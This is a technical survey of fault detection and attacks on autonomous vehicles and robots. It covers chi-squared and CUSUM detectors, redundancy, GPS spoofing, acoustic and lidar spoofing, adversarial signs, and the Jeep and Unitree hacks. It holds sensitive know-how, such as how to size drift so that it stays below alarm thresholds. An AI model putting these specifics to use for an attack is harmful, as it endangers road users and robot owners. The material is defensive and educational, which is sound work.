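The statistic z is the squared size of the residual, measured relative to its normal scatter. When the noise is Gaussian and the residual has m components, z follows a chi-squared distribution with mean m. The software raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold.

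Suppose that, ten times a second, the delivery vehicle compares its receiver's two horizontal coordinates with a position calculated from its cameras and map, and that each coordinate of the residual normally has a standard deviation of 2 metres. A threshold that healthy readings exceed once in 1,000 would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds. To reduce that to one a day, the engineer has to raise the threshold on z to about 27. A sudden 10-metre error will still trigger the alarm within two or three readings on average, because it adds (10/2)² = 25 to the average z of 2.

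A persistent 3-metre error raises the average z only from 2 to 4.25, far below the threshold. The chi-squared test would take about nine minutes on average to notice it, because it judges each reading alone. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds the evidence up:

Sₖ = max(0, Sₖ₋₁ + zₖ − b)

The sum starts at zero. At each step the software adds the new z and subtracts a fixed amount b, which must be larger than m, or the sum would climb even without a fault. When the sum passes a threshold τ, the software raises an alarm and resets the sum to zero. With b = 3 and τ = 40, false alarms in the example are about as rare as before, but the 3-metre error raises the sum by 1.25 per reading and triggers an alarm in a little over three seconds.

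Both tests can miss drift. In Murguia and Ruths' equations, a sensor fault enters the state estimate as well as the measurement. If the vehicle predicts its position mainly from the same receiver, the estimate follows the faulty readings, the residual shrinks back towards zero, and x̂ is off by nearly the full sensor error. The example avoids this only because the prediction comes from the cameras and map. An attacker can also evade the tests by shaping a false signal to stay below the threshold.

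The thresholds also depend on knowing Σ. Kabaoglu and Sariel note that sensor noise varies with the hardware and its calibration, and that manufacturers often publish only average values, if any. Realistic test data are also scarce, because a team may need hundreds of flights to encounter one natural anomaly. Their own collection contains over 52 hours of real flights with no artificial faults. Its 1,396 flights average just over two minutes each, which is long enough to show jumps and jitter but probably not the effects of months of wear.

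### Isolating the part and measuring the fault

A large residual between the receiver and the cameras doesn't show which of them is wrong, but a third source can. If the position from the wheel sensors agrees with the cameras and not with the receiver, the receiver is probably wrong.

Another approach is to model each suspected fault in advance. Kabaoglu and Sariel describe a system for wheeled robots that runs several Kalman filters, a standard kind of estimator, in parallel. Each filter is built around a particular failure, such as a bad tyre or gyroscope, and a neural network combines the filters' outputs to identify the failure that best fits the readings.

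Identification then determines what the vehicle can do with the faulty part. If the receiver's positions are a steady 10 metres too far east, the software can subtract 10 metres. If the error is growing, a correction will soon be out of date, so ignoring the receiver is safer.

None of these steps finds the source of the fault, because isolation would point to the receiver whichever of the four causes produced the 10-metre error.

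### How many copies a machine needs

A machine can tolerate a fault without diagnosing it by carrying duplicate parts and ignoring the one whose output differs from the others. The number of copies it needs depends on how the parts fail. In the table, f is the number of failures the machine must tolerate.

| How a failed part behaves | Copies needed | For one failure |
|---|---|---|
| It falls silent | f + 1 | 2 |
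| It sends a wrong value to a trusted voter | 2f + 1 | 3 |
| It may send different values to different recipients, in unsigned messages | 3f + 1 | 4 |

If failed components always stop producing output, any component that still produces output is correct, so the system needs only one working component. This is why engineers often design a component to shut itself down when it detects an internal error.

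When a part may keep sending wrong values, the system needs more correct copies of that part than faulty ones. With three sensors, two good readings outvote one bad reading. Working sensors rarely give identical readings, so the voter, which combines them, often takes the middle value. If three receivers place the vehicle at 0.2, 0.5 and 10 metres along a kerb, the middle value is 0.5 and the bad receiver has hardly any influence. The voter must also work correctly, since nothing checks it.

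The third row applies when there is no trusted voter and several computers have to agree among themselves. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease proved in the early 1980s that three computers can't guarantee agreement if one of them may send the others different values. Suppose computer A sends B a position of 0 and sends C a position of 10. When B and C exchange the values they received, C reports 10. B can't tell whether A sent two different values or A sent 0 to both and C is misreporting it.

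Adding a fourth computer, D, solves this problem. If A is faulty, B, C and D can exchange the values they received from it, so that all three have the same three reports and apply the same rule to them. If C is faulty, B has the value it received from A and a matching report from D, which together outweigh C's report.

A computer can give different receivers conflicting values without any attacker. A failing transmitter may produce a voltage halfway between 0 and 1, which one receiver reads as 0 and another as 1. Digital signatures reduce the number of copies of the computer needed to tolerate this fault. If computer A sent different signed values to B and C, C could forward its message to B, and B would have proof that A had sent both.

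### When the copies fail together

The case for voting rests on a simple calculation. Suppose that each of three sensors has a probability p of 1 in 1,000 of failing in a given hour, and that the failures are independent. The majority is lost if at least two fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p² = 0.000003

That is about 3 in a million, compared with 1,000 in a million for a single sensor.

Suppose that a tenth of each sensor's failures are common-cause failures, which disable all three sensors at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply. The probability of a common-cause failure is then a tenth of 1 in 1,000, or 100 in a million. Independent failures still contribute between 2 and 3 in a million, so the total is about 102 in a million. The three-sensor system is therefore roughly 10 times as reliable as one sensor, compared with more than 300 times in the first calculation.

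Adding more copies of the same sensor hardly helps. With five sensors, independent failures would defeat the majority only about once in 100 million hours, but the shared cause would still defeat it 100 times in a million hours. Money would be much better spent on a second power supply than on a fourth and fifth sensor. The result depends almost entirely on the fraction of failures that share a cause, which is hard to estimate because such failures are rare.

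Three receivers of the same model on the delivery vehicle's roof would handle one of the four causes of the 10-metre error, because if one receiver ages, the other two outvote it. But the coordinate bug shifts all three positions equally, and a reflection or a spoofed signal will probably reach all three receivers. Sensors that work on different physical principles share fewer weaknesses, so cameras are a useful check on a satellite receiver. Even different sensors can fail together, since fog degrades both cameras and lidar, and every sensor on the vehicle may depend on one battery.

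### Copies and versions of software

Identical copies of a program are the extreme case of a common cause. If three computers run the same program on the same input, a bug gives all three the same wrong answer, so voting cannot detect it. Copies do protect against a bit error or a failed processor, and they can help with bugs that depend on timing, which may differ between machines.

One remedy is to have separate teams write different programs from the same specification and combine the programs' outputs by vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this idea in an experiment published in 1986. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million inputs.

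The programs were individually good, and six of them never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, and a statistical test rejected independence at the 99% confidence level. Some programmers, without copying from each other, had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, such as geometry in which three points lie on a line.

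Critics objected that students on a university exercise differ from professional teams. That limits what the experiment can show about the number of shared failures in industry, but it gives no reason to assume that professionals' mistakes are independent. Voting among the diverse versions still gave fewer failures on average than a single version, though the improvement was much smaller than the independence formula predicts. An engineer can reasonably use diverse software, but should not base a safety argument on the product of the versions' failure probabilities.

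Writing several versions of every program also takes more work. Pairing a complex program with a much simpler one provides diversity with less work. Bulusu lists Simplex, an arrangement of this kind, among the standard defences for computer-controlled machines. A sophisticated controller normally drives the machine, while a monitor checks whether a simple, thoroughly verified controller could still recover from the machine's current state. If the machine is about to leave the set of recoverable states, the simple controller takes over. The two programs are less likely to contain the same mistake because they have different jobs, but both can still go wrong if the state estimate x̂ is wrong.

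### Degraded operation and the safe stop

A vehicle that has lost a sensor can sometimes keep operating in a degraded mode, for example by driving more slowly, keeping to simple roads or refusing new deliveries. Slower driving makes up for poorer information because the vehicle travels less far before it can react. The vehicle makes a safe stop when even degraded operation is too risky.

How quickly the vehicle must stop depends on what still works. Suppose the delivery vehicle loses every outside reference and estimates its position from its wheels and gyroscope, with a sideways error that grows by 1% of the distance travelled. The error reaches Reid and colleagues' limit for local streets, 0.29 metres, after 29 metres. At 30 miles per hour, gentle braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 30 metres. The vehicle's position estimate is therefore just about accurate enough for it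 to brake in its lane, but not to drive on in search of a parking space.

To stop safely after a fault, a vehicle needs working brakes, some steering and enough power to finish the manoeuvre. If these share a power supply with the failed part, the fallback can't be relied on. The vehicle also has to stop somewhere safe, since halting on a level crossing would put it in more danger. A drone with a failing motor can't halt in mid-air, so its fallback has to be a controlled landing, which requires enough thrust and some knowledge of what is underneath.

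False alarms become more disruptive at this stage. If every alarm led straight to a stop, the detector in the earlier example, with one false alarm a day per vehicle, would cause 3,000 needless stops a day in a fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's, though that rate may sound acceptable for one vehicle. A degraded mode gives the software time to gather more readings before stopping the vehicle. This mode offers less protection against a bug that every vehicle shares, because the whole fleet may then stop within minutes, and even safely stopped cars can block an ambulance's route.

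## Attacks through sensors and physical surroundings

Voting and residual tests work well against worn parts because wear doesn't depend on how the tests are designed. An attacker, however, can study the tests and choose an error they won't catch. The attacker may not need access to the vehicle's computers, since a sensor responds to any signal of the right physical kind, whoever sends it.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles*, reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and the defences against them. They stress that a false reading causes harm only if it survives the later stages of the loop and changes how the vehicle moves. Researchers have tested many attacks on a single sensor or model, and a high success rate there may not carry over to a whole vehicle.

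### False satellite signals

A GPS receiver measures its distance from each satellite by timing coded signals. The codes for ordinary civil signals are public, so an attacker can broadcast imitations. Radio waves travel about 0.3 metres in a nanosecond, so if an imitation arrives 33 nanoseconds later than the genuine signal would, the satellite seems 10 metres further away. An attacker who sets a separate delay for each imitated satellite can choose the position that the receiver computes.

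In a "carry-off" attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, false signals gradually overpower the genuine ones while the receiver keeps producing plausible positions. The reported position drifts away smoothly, without a conspicuous jump.

Carrying three satellite-navigation receivers is little protection against counterfeit signals, because one transmitter can mislead all of them. If a single antenna sends all the counterfeit satellite signals, they travel the same path to any given receiver and are delayed equally. The receiver can't distinguish an equal delay from an error in its own clock, which it corrects automatically. Receivers at opposite ends of a roof therefore compute the same false position, and a vote among them doesn't reveal the error. Identical positions can still expose the attack, since genuine signals would place the receivers a few metres apart. Ordinary noise can mask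 a difference that small, so this check needs precise receivers or many readings.

Researchers have taken control of real vehicles with false GPS signals. *QUADFormer* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which such signals captured a small drone, the Hornet Mini, and led to its crash. *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots* (Guo, Kim and colleagues, 2017) mentions a yacht that researchers hijacked in a 2013 demonstration. It also attributes Iran's capture of an American surveillance drone in 2011 to GPS spoofing, though that explanation rests largely on Iranian claims.

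Self-driving cars are harder to attack because they combine satellite positions with data from lidar and motion sensors. In 2020 Junjie Shen and colleagues designed an attack that exploits moments when the other sources are uncertain and the satellite position dominates the car's position estimate. They simulated it on recorded sensor data from six drives. When an attack could last two minutes, the best settings shifted the estimate far enough to send the car off the road at least 97% of the time. An attacker would have to find those settings and stay close to the car throughout the attack.

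### Sound that imitates motion

A drone's gyroscope is usually a chip with a tiny mass that vibrates in one direction. When the drone turns, the Coriolis effect pushes the mass sideways, and the chip converts this movement into a rate of rotation. Sound at the mass's resonant frequency can also shake it sideways, causing the chip to output a false rate of rotation.

In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Yunmok Son and colleagues played sound at 15 gyroscope models and found resonant frequencies in seven. They then attacked two flying drones with vulnerable gyroscopes, and one lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021) attributes the crashes to the feedback loop, in which the controller used the disturbed gyroscope readings to command the motors. Son's team had built the drone themselves,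 so the result doesn't give a success rate for commercial models.

A single tone can bring a drone down but can't steer it. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) points out that the false rotation the tone induces swings between positive and negative, so it has no consistent direction. Later attacks gained more control. *Light Commands* (2020) reports that one of them, WALNUT, exploits aliasing. When a chip samples a fast vibration at fixed intervals, the vibration can look slow or even constant, just as a spinning wheel can seem to stand still on film. WALNUT uses this effect to control the output of accelerometers, and was demonstrated on a toy car.

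*Banshee* (2026) uses sound to attack a current commercial drone's gimbal, the motorised mount that uses motion sensors to keep the camera steady. The sound makes the sensors register false motion, and the gimbal compensates by turning the camera slightly to one side. The attackers first modelled how the gimbal responds to sound, then adjusted the sound during flight to shift the camera in a chosen direction. This could make the tracking software lose its target or switch to another one.

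Sound remains an unreliable way to attack sensors. Zhang and colleagues note that it needs close range and careful aim, and that background noise and the sensor's mounting and shielding affect it. Some flight controllers carry several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, and this variety helps against attacks as well as wear.

### Light that adds or removes objects

A lidar measures distance by firing a laser pulse and timing its return. A pulse that returns after 200 nanoseconds has travelled 60 metres, so the lidar records a point 30 metres away. An attacker can create a false point at a chosen distance by sending a pulse that arrives at the right moment, and enough of these points can form the outline of a car. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) traces this weakness to the shared physical channel, through which the sensor accepts an attacker's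 pulse as a genuine return.

An attacker can also make a lidar miss a real object. Many lidars record only one or two echoes per pulse and discard echoes that seem to come from extremely close by. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that creates false echoes within this excluded zone. The lidar records the false echo instead of the genuine one, then discards it as too close, leaving no point for the object. The attack also worked when the lidar recorded two echoes per pulse.

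LiDAR spoofing attacks have become much stronger. According to *SLAMSpoof* (2025), the first ones injected a few hundred points, while the best current injection attack compromises about 7,000 points, or 99% of those within an 83-degree arc. The best removal attack erases almost all points within 80 degrees.

Newer lidars randomise the timing of their pulses or give each pulse a recognisable pattern. *Navigating Threats* (2024) reports that these features make it hard to inject a chosen shape, which requires the attacker to know when the lidar will fire. It also reports that attackers can still hide an object by flooding the sensor with rapid laser pulses, because this needs no synchronisation. *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark of simulated lidar attacks, assumes a roadside attacker who relies on publicly known scan patterns. This seems realistic for older lidars but less so for injection into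 the newer ones.

Attackers can also bypass a lidar's optics and disrupt its internal circuits with electromagnetic interference. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) tested this on five commercial lidars, three rotating and two with tiny moving mirrors. The interference could remove or inject points, hide a chosen object from 5 metres away, and switch off two popular models. The attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) needs no transmitter because it uses ordinary flat mirrors to redirect the lidar's own beams, which can make an object vanish or appear somewhere else. The resulting driving errors were observed in a simulator, so they are weaker evidence than the hardware tests.

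Even a convincing false object may not make a car brake. Zhang and colleagues consider it difficult to make one appear within 5 metres of a modern lidar, where it would trigger an emergency stop. They think a moving false object further away is more practical, because the car's software may predict that the object will cross the car's path.

Lidar also helps vehicles find their position, by matching each scan to a map or to earlier scans. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) found that conventional spoofing often fails in streets and buildings, which have many distinctive features to match. Their attack, which coordinates the false points from one scan to the next to suggest a consistent movement, succeeded much more often in those surroundings.

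### Printed patterns that mislead a camera

A camera's classifier converts pixel values into a score for each kind of object. Suppose the score for "stop sign" is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, with weights whose average size is 0.01. If an attacker changes every pixel by 0.01, each in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, though no single pixel has changed visibly. Real networks aren't simple sums, but an attacker with access to a network can still calculate which pixel changes lower a score fastest.

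A sticker on a sign can't alter every pixel in the camera image, so it makes larger changes in a small area. It also has to work at many distances and angles and in different light, so researchers optimise the pattern over a range of these conditions. When they don't have access to a car's software, they design the pattern against a public model and test whether it also works on the car.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In a broader test, however, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) found that such attacks usually failed. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, they reproduced three older attacks that hide stop signs or speed-limit signs and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and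 pattern three times each. Two combinations succeeded every time and the other 28 failed every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred the attacks between models.

Both successes involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. The patterns had transferred in fewer than half of the original tests, so this car was more vulnerable than the academic models. Three runs also provide little evidence about a single combination, since an attack that works half the time would fail three times in a row in one case out of eight.

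The cars' memory explains part of the low success rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car might otherwise detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack independently succeeds at each with probability 0.9, it hides the sign 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough.

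The tests took place on a rooftop car park in bright sunlight, at 5 miles per hour. They measured whether the dashboard displayed the sign, but not whether the car obeyed it.

### Tampering and vandalism

Some attacks require no knowledge of sensors. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The cones did no damage, but they triggered the same safe stop that a sensor fault would. In February 2024, a crowd in the same city set fire to a Waymo car.

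Guo and colleagues tested several kinds of tampering on a small wheeled robot in a laboratory. Their detector took 0.23 seconds to notice a cut lidar cable, 0.55 seconds to notice a partly blocked lidar, and 0.76 seconds to notice a jammed wheel. Subtler tampering may take much longer to find. For example, twisting a camera by one degree makes objects 30 metres away appear to shift by half a metre, but the camera still passes its own electrical tests.

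Once a cable has been deliberately cut, the damage is an internal fault and the repair is the same as for a cable that has worn through, but preventing a recurrence requires different measures. Locked covers, tamper switches and a calibration check before each trip help against an intruder with little time, but they help much less against an employee with a key.

### Errors that stay below the alarm

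Murguia and Ruths point out that fault detection has mostly focused on errors with a known structure, such as a constant bias or random errors from a known distribution. The errors an attacker introduces may not have this kind of structure.

Suppose he makes the delivery vehicle's satellite position drift sideways by 0.3 metres a second. At ten readings a second, each reading moves by only 3 centimetres, which the normal 2-metre scatter hides. Suppose also that the vehicle predicts each position from its last estimate and its speed, then corrects the prediction by a tenth of the residual. The estimate follows the false readings and settles about 0.3 metres behind them:

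average residual = 0.03 / 0.1 = 0.3 metres

average z = 2 + (0.3 / 2)² ≈ 2.02

The average z without an attack is 2, so the chi-squared test and CUSUM have little to detect. After a minute the drift reaches 0.3 × 60 = 18 metres, and x̂ has shifted by nearly as much.

Comparing the satellite receiver with the cameras and map, as in the earlier example, works much better. With the same CUSUM settings (b = 3 and τ = 40), the alarm would sound after roughly 11 seconds, but by then the satellite position would be about 3.4 metres off, more than ten times Reid and colleagues' limit for local streets. The vehicle therefore has to limit the receiver's influence before the alarm as well as after it.

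An attacker who knows the detector can calculate how large a deviation will not trigger an alarm. Murguia and Ruths study "zero-alarm attacks", which keep the test statistic at or below its threshold. In the example, an attacker who controls the readings completely could hold z just under the chi-squared threshold of 27, which permits a constant residual of 2 × √27 ≈ 10.4 metres. A test with memory, such as CUSUM, constrains him more, but he could still sustain a z of up to b = 3, or a residual of about 3.5 metres.

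Besides making sensor data drift slowly, an attacker can change it briefly and occasionally. Wang, Yang and colleagues note that these changes can pass for ordinary sensor errors. They also describe replay attacks, in which the attacker records normal readings and feeds them back later. Hard manoeuvres make detection more difficult, because a threshold that suits steady flight may be wrong during a sharp turn.

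### Authentication and challenges

Cryptography can show that a message came from a satellite. Europe's Galileo system began offering this as an operational service in 2025. The satellite sends authentication codes that depend on a secret key and reveals the key a little later. The receiver can then check the codes, which an attacker couldn't have computed before the key was revealed.

The service relies on the receiver's clock being roughly right, because anyone can produce valid codes for old messages once the key is public. It also authenticates a message's content but not its arrival time, which the receiver uses to compute distance. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and quickly rebroadcast them, and the messages will still be valid but the added delay will make the computed distance wrong.

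Another approach uses the encrypted military signals, which an attacker can't generate. Guo and colleagues cite Mark Psiaki and colleagues, who compared these signals at two receivers. The receivers don't need the key, because a genuine signal leaves the same unreadable pattern in both recordings. But the second receiver must be somewhere the attacker's signal doesn't reach, and the two need a communication link.

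Sensors that transmit a signal can check whether an attacker is faking its reflection. PyCRA, a method that Yasser Shoukry and colleagues published in 2015, briefly switches off a sensor's transmitter at random moments. Genuine reflections stop too, so any signal that still arrives must come from someone else. The method works only if the attacker can't notice the pause and react before the sensor takes its next sample. In 2016 Hocheol Shin and colleagues managed to do this by sampling faster than the defender.

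Newer lidars use random pulse timing, a related defence, but removal attacks have defeated it. Mirrors defeat any check of a pulse's identity because they return the lidar's own pulse. Cameras and satellite receivers can't use such challenges because they only receive signals.

A vehicle's controller can check for false sensor readings by adding small random variations to its commands and testing whether the readings reflect them. If an attacker replays earlier readings, they won't contain the right variations. The variations make control slightly rougher, and an attacker who can observe the commands and simulate the vehicle could imitate its response.

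### Checks against the vehicle's own motion

A vehicle can move only in certain ways in response to its commands. Guo and colleagues use this as additional evidence in their detector RIDS, which they later developed into RoboADS. RIDS runs several estimators in parallel, each assuming that a different sensor is trustworthy. An estimator predicts the robot's next state from its last state and the commands, corrects the prediction with the trusted sensor, and compares the result with the other sensors' readings. If the trusted sensor's readings are false, they fit the prediction badly and the estimator's likelihood falls. RIDS selects the most likely estimator and raises an alarm when large discrepancies persist.

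RIDS was tested on a robot with a wheel sensor, a lidar and an indoor positioning system. In 20 runs, 11 with attacks and nine without, its false-positive and false-negative rates per time step averaged 0.86% and 0.97%. It took an average of 0.35 seconds to detect attacks on sensors and 0.61 seconds to detect attacks on the wheels. It identified the sensors giving false readings even when two of the three were affected.

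RIDS assumes that at least one sensor hasn't been compromised and that the attacker hasn't reached the planner, where the detector runs. To avoid an alarm in these tests, an attacker would have had to keep a position error below 2 centimetres or a speed change below 6 millimetres a second. The robot moved at only about 5 centimetres a second, so an undetected speed change could be about 13% of its speed. These limits also depend on a precise indoor positioning system. A car that relies on ordinary satellite positioning would have to tolerate much larger discrepancies.

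Nagata and colleagues propose a similar check for lidar positioning. It compares the movement implied by the lidar with that measured by inertial sensors (accelerometers and gyroscopes), and it detected their attack. The check assumes that the inertial sensors are genuine and haven't drifted far. An attacker could try to disrupt those sensors with sound at the same time. *Light Commands* mentions an attack by Nashimoto and colleagues that used sound against an algorithm that combines data from several motion sensors.

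Adding a second kind of sensor can help even without a formal detector. Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian at 25 kilometres per hour while a jammer interfered with its radar. With radar alone, the car detected the pedestrian too late and hit them, but it stopped in time when it also had the camera's detections. When the software confirmed an object after two detections in two attempts, the car crashed less often than when the software required nine out of twelve, but it sometimes braked too early. Waiting for more evidence filters out random errors but leaves less time to brake when a jammer delays the first detection.

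Combining sensors doesn't guarantee protection against attacks. Zhang and colleagues describe a physical object whose shape misleads a camera and a lidar at once, and another attack that manipulates only the lidar but makes its data dominate the combined result. Only four of the 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their review were tested on a system that combined sensors. For the other 55, the published success rates don't show how well the attacks would work against most self-driving cars, which do combine sensors.

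### Training against the attack

Adversarial training exposes a network to attacks while it learns. For each training picture x with correct label y, the software looks for the alteration δ that causes the largest error L, within a limit ε, and then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ: average of [ max L(f(x + δ; θ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

Adversarial training assumes that real attacks resemble the altered inputs used in training. A network trained against faint changes across a whole picture may still fail when a small, bright sticker covers one corner. The search for altered inputs also has to find strong attacks, or the network learns to resist only weak ones.

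Defences of this general kind have a poor record against people who try to break them. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine newly published defences for image classifiers and found that seven worked mainly by making good attacks hard to calculate. The researchers adapted their attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly. Adversarial training held up better, though only within its stated limit.

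A car can also check whether a detection makes sense over time, since a sticker often fools the detector in some frames but not others. Zhang and colleagues describe an adaptive attack on such checks, in which a projector casts a misleading pattern onto a sign in short bursts.

### How many false readings an estimator can correct

Secure state estimation is meant to recover the true state when some readings are false and nobody knows which. Suppose five sensors measure the same distance and report 10.0, 10.1, 9.9, 30 and 30 metres, and an attacker controls the last two. The mean is 18, about 8 metres too high, but the median is 10.1. Whatever values the attacker gives those two sensors, the median stays between 9.9 and 10.1, the range of the other three readings. If the attacker also sets a third sensor to 30, the median becomes 30.

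In 2014, Hamza Fawzi, Paulo Tabuada and Suhas Diggavi proved a general version of this limit for linear systems without noise. A state is observable if the readings over several time steps determine it uniquely. An estimator can correct for any q corrupted sensors only if the state stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

To see why, suppose that after some set of 2q sensors is removed, the remaining sensors can't distinguish between two different states, x and x′. Divide the removed sensors into groups A and B of q sensors each. If the true state is x, the attacker can make group A report what it would report for x′. If the true state is x′, the attacker can make group B report what it would report for x. The readings are identical in both cases, so no calculation can determine which state is the true one.

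In the distance example, removing any four of the five sensors leaves one that still measures the distance, so the estimator can correct two corrupted sensors. The number it can correct doesn't depend only on how many sensors there are. A vehicle with two position sensors and three speed sensors also has five, but removing both position sensors leaves its position unknown, because speed readings show how far it has moved but not where it started. The vehicle therefore can't be sure of correcting even one corrupted sensor.

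RIDS identified two false sensors out of three without violating this limit, because those attacks weren't the worst possible ones. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design false readings that make the wrong estimator look as likely as the right one. They expect RIDS to raise an alarm even then, as long as one sensor is genuine, but it might identify the wrong sensor as false. Detecting q false sensors requires only that the state stay observable after any q sensors are removed, so an alarm is sometimes possible when correction isn't.

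Real estimators also have to cope with noise, which lets an attacker introduce small errors undetected. They can also require a lot of calculation. If five of 20 sensors may be false, there are 15,504 possible sets of false sensors, although faster methods can avoid checking them all. The most important assumption is the value of q, because one false satellite signal that reaches all five receivers on a roof corrupts five sensors.

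## Attacks through software, networks and instructions

An attacker who gets into the vehicle's software can command the brakes directly, without having to deceive a sensor and rely on the software to turn the wrong estimate into a wrong movement. During such an attack, the sensors may agree with each other and the estimate x̂ may be accurate, so a check that compares sensors would not detect it.

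### From a network connection to the brakes

An intruder needs a way in, such as a mobile connection, a software update or a technician's laptop. The first program they reach rarely controls a motor, so they usually have to move from it to a computer that can send messages to the machine's controllers, and then send a false command.

In many cars, an attacker who gets that far can easily complete the last step. The controllers for the brakes, steering and engine share a Controller Area Network, or CAN bus, a pair of wires on which every controller receives every message. Each message starts with an identifier that gives its subject and priority, but the basic protocol has no way to verify the sender. If the radio sends a correctly formatted braking request under the cruise control's identifier, the brake controller can't distinguish it from a real one. This design was reasonable in the 1980s,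 when nothing on the bus was connected to the outside world.

*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) describes how two American university groups sent messages on a car's bus in 2010 that stopped the engine and interfered with the brakes. Critics objected that anyone with physical access to a car could just as well cut a cable. A year later, the same groups produced the same effects remotely after getting in through the radio's music player, the Bluetooth software and the car's mobile connection.

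Maintenance can expose a machine to attack even when it has no internet connection. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues, 2025) describes a virus that infected American military drone systems at Creech Air Force Base in 2011 and recorded the pilots' keystrokes. It spread on removable drives, which bypassed the barrier between classified and public networks.

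### The Jeep Cherokee

In July 2015 Chris Valasek and Charlie Miller showed they could control parts of an unaltered 2014 Jeep Cherokee from miles away. Fortune (2015) reported that the journalist Andy Greenberg volunteered to be in the car on a highway while they did it.

Valasek and Miller got in through the car's radio, which had its own mobile connection. According to CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, some of these radios ran services that listened for connections on the Sprint phone network. The radio was also connected to both of the car's CAN buses. A separate chip inside the radio handled the buses, so taking over the entertainment system didn't immediately let Valasek and Miller send bus messages. They loaded modified firmware onto that chip and could then send messages through it. No further barrier protected the steering, which shared a bus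 with the radio.

The steering controller accepted commands from the bus because the car had features that helped it park and steered it back when it drifted out of its lane. Neither feature was defective. Valasek and Miller had observed in earlier work that new technology in a vehicle makes new attacks possible. A self-driving vehicle is the extreme case, since software commands all of its movements.

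*Wired* reported that the attackers could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. CERT/CC notes that the vehicles' safety systems mitigate this type of attack but don't prevent it.

Fiat Chrysler, the manufacturer, recalled 1,416,903 vehicles. In its filing with the US road-safety regulator, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017), the company maintained that it had not determined that a defect existed and was acting to protect its customers. A radio that lets a stranger send commands to the car has a vulnerability, whether or not it is legally a defect. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the record that opened the regulator's own inquiry, lists the demonstration as the only incident and no complaints, crashes or injuries.

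On 22 July 2015 the phone company closed the long-range connection for every affected car at once. Removing the flaw itself required new software, which Fiat Chrysler offered as a download and mailed to owners on USB drives. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461*, 38% of the vehicles had the new software by October 2015 (2016 edition) and 98.6% had it by July 2017 (2017 edition). Mailing the drives may also have taught owners to trust USB drives that arrive by mail, which attackers could exploit by sending malicious ones.

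### Unitree's walking robots

In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a security flaw in four models made by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer of four-legged and humanoid robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that owners use Bluetooth to tell a new robot which Wi-Fi network to join. The robot expects encrypted messages, but the key is stored in its software, and Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that all G1 humanoids and other Unitree models share the same key. Anyone with that key could pass as an authorised user and insert a command among the network details, which the robot would then run with full privileges.

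This chain is much shorter than the Jeep's because the attacker gains complete access at the first step and doesn't have to move from an entertainment system to the motors.

Makris and Finisterre had contacted Unitree in May, and Makris says the company stopped answering in July. At the end of September, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes. Makris wondered whether the company was adding such weaknesses on purpose or was just careless, and said either would be equally bad. The two possibilities belong in different classes because a deliberate weakness is a backdoor, while a careless one is an ordinary bug. The robot behaves the same way in both cases, but a customer who suspects a backdoor has little reason to trust the company's next update.

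In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published another Bluetooth attack, on the G1 EDU version of Unitree's humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity agency, confirms that somebody nearby could take full control of the robot without pairing or a password. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a Unitree cloud service also gave any logged-in customer the secret key of any robot. Unitree fixed the cloud service in July and released new firmware on 1 September, but Laflamme hadn't tested the firmware. He praised the company for responding quickly this time.

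Unitree's robots may not be unusually insecure. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, who founded the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that researchers concentrate on Unitree's robots because they are affordable and easy to get. IOActive (2026) reports that its researchers found nearly 50 vulnerabilities in 2017 when they examined over a dozen robots from several makers.

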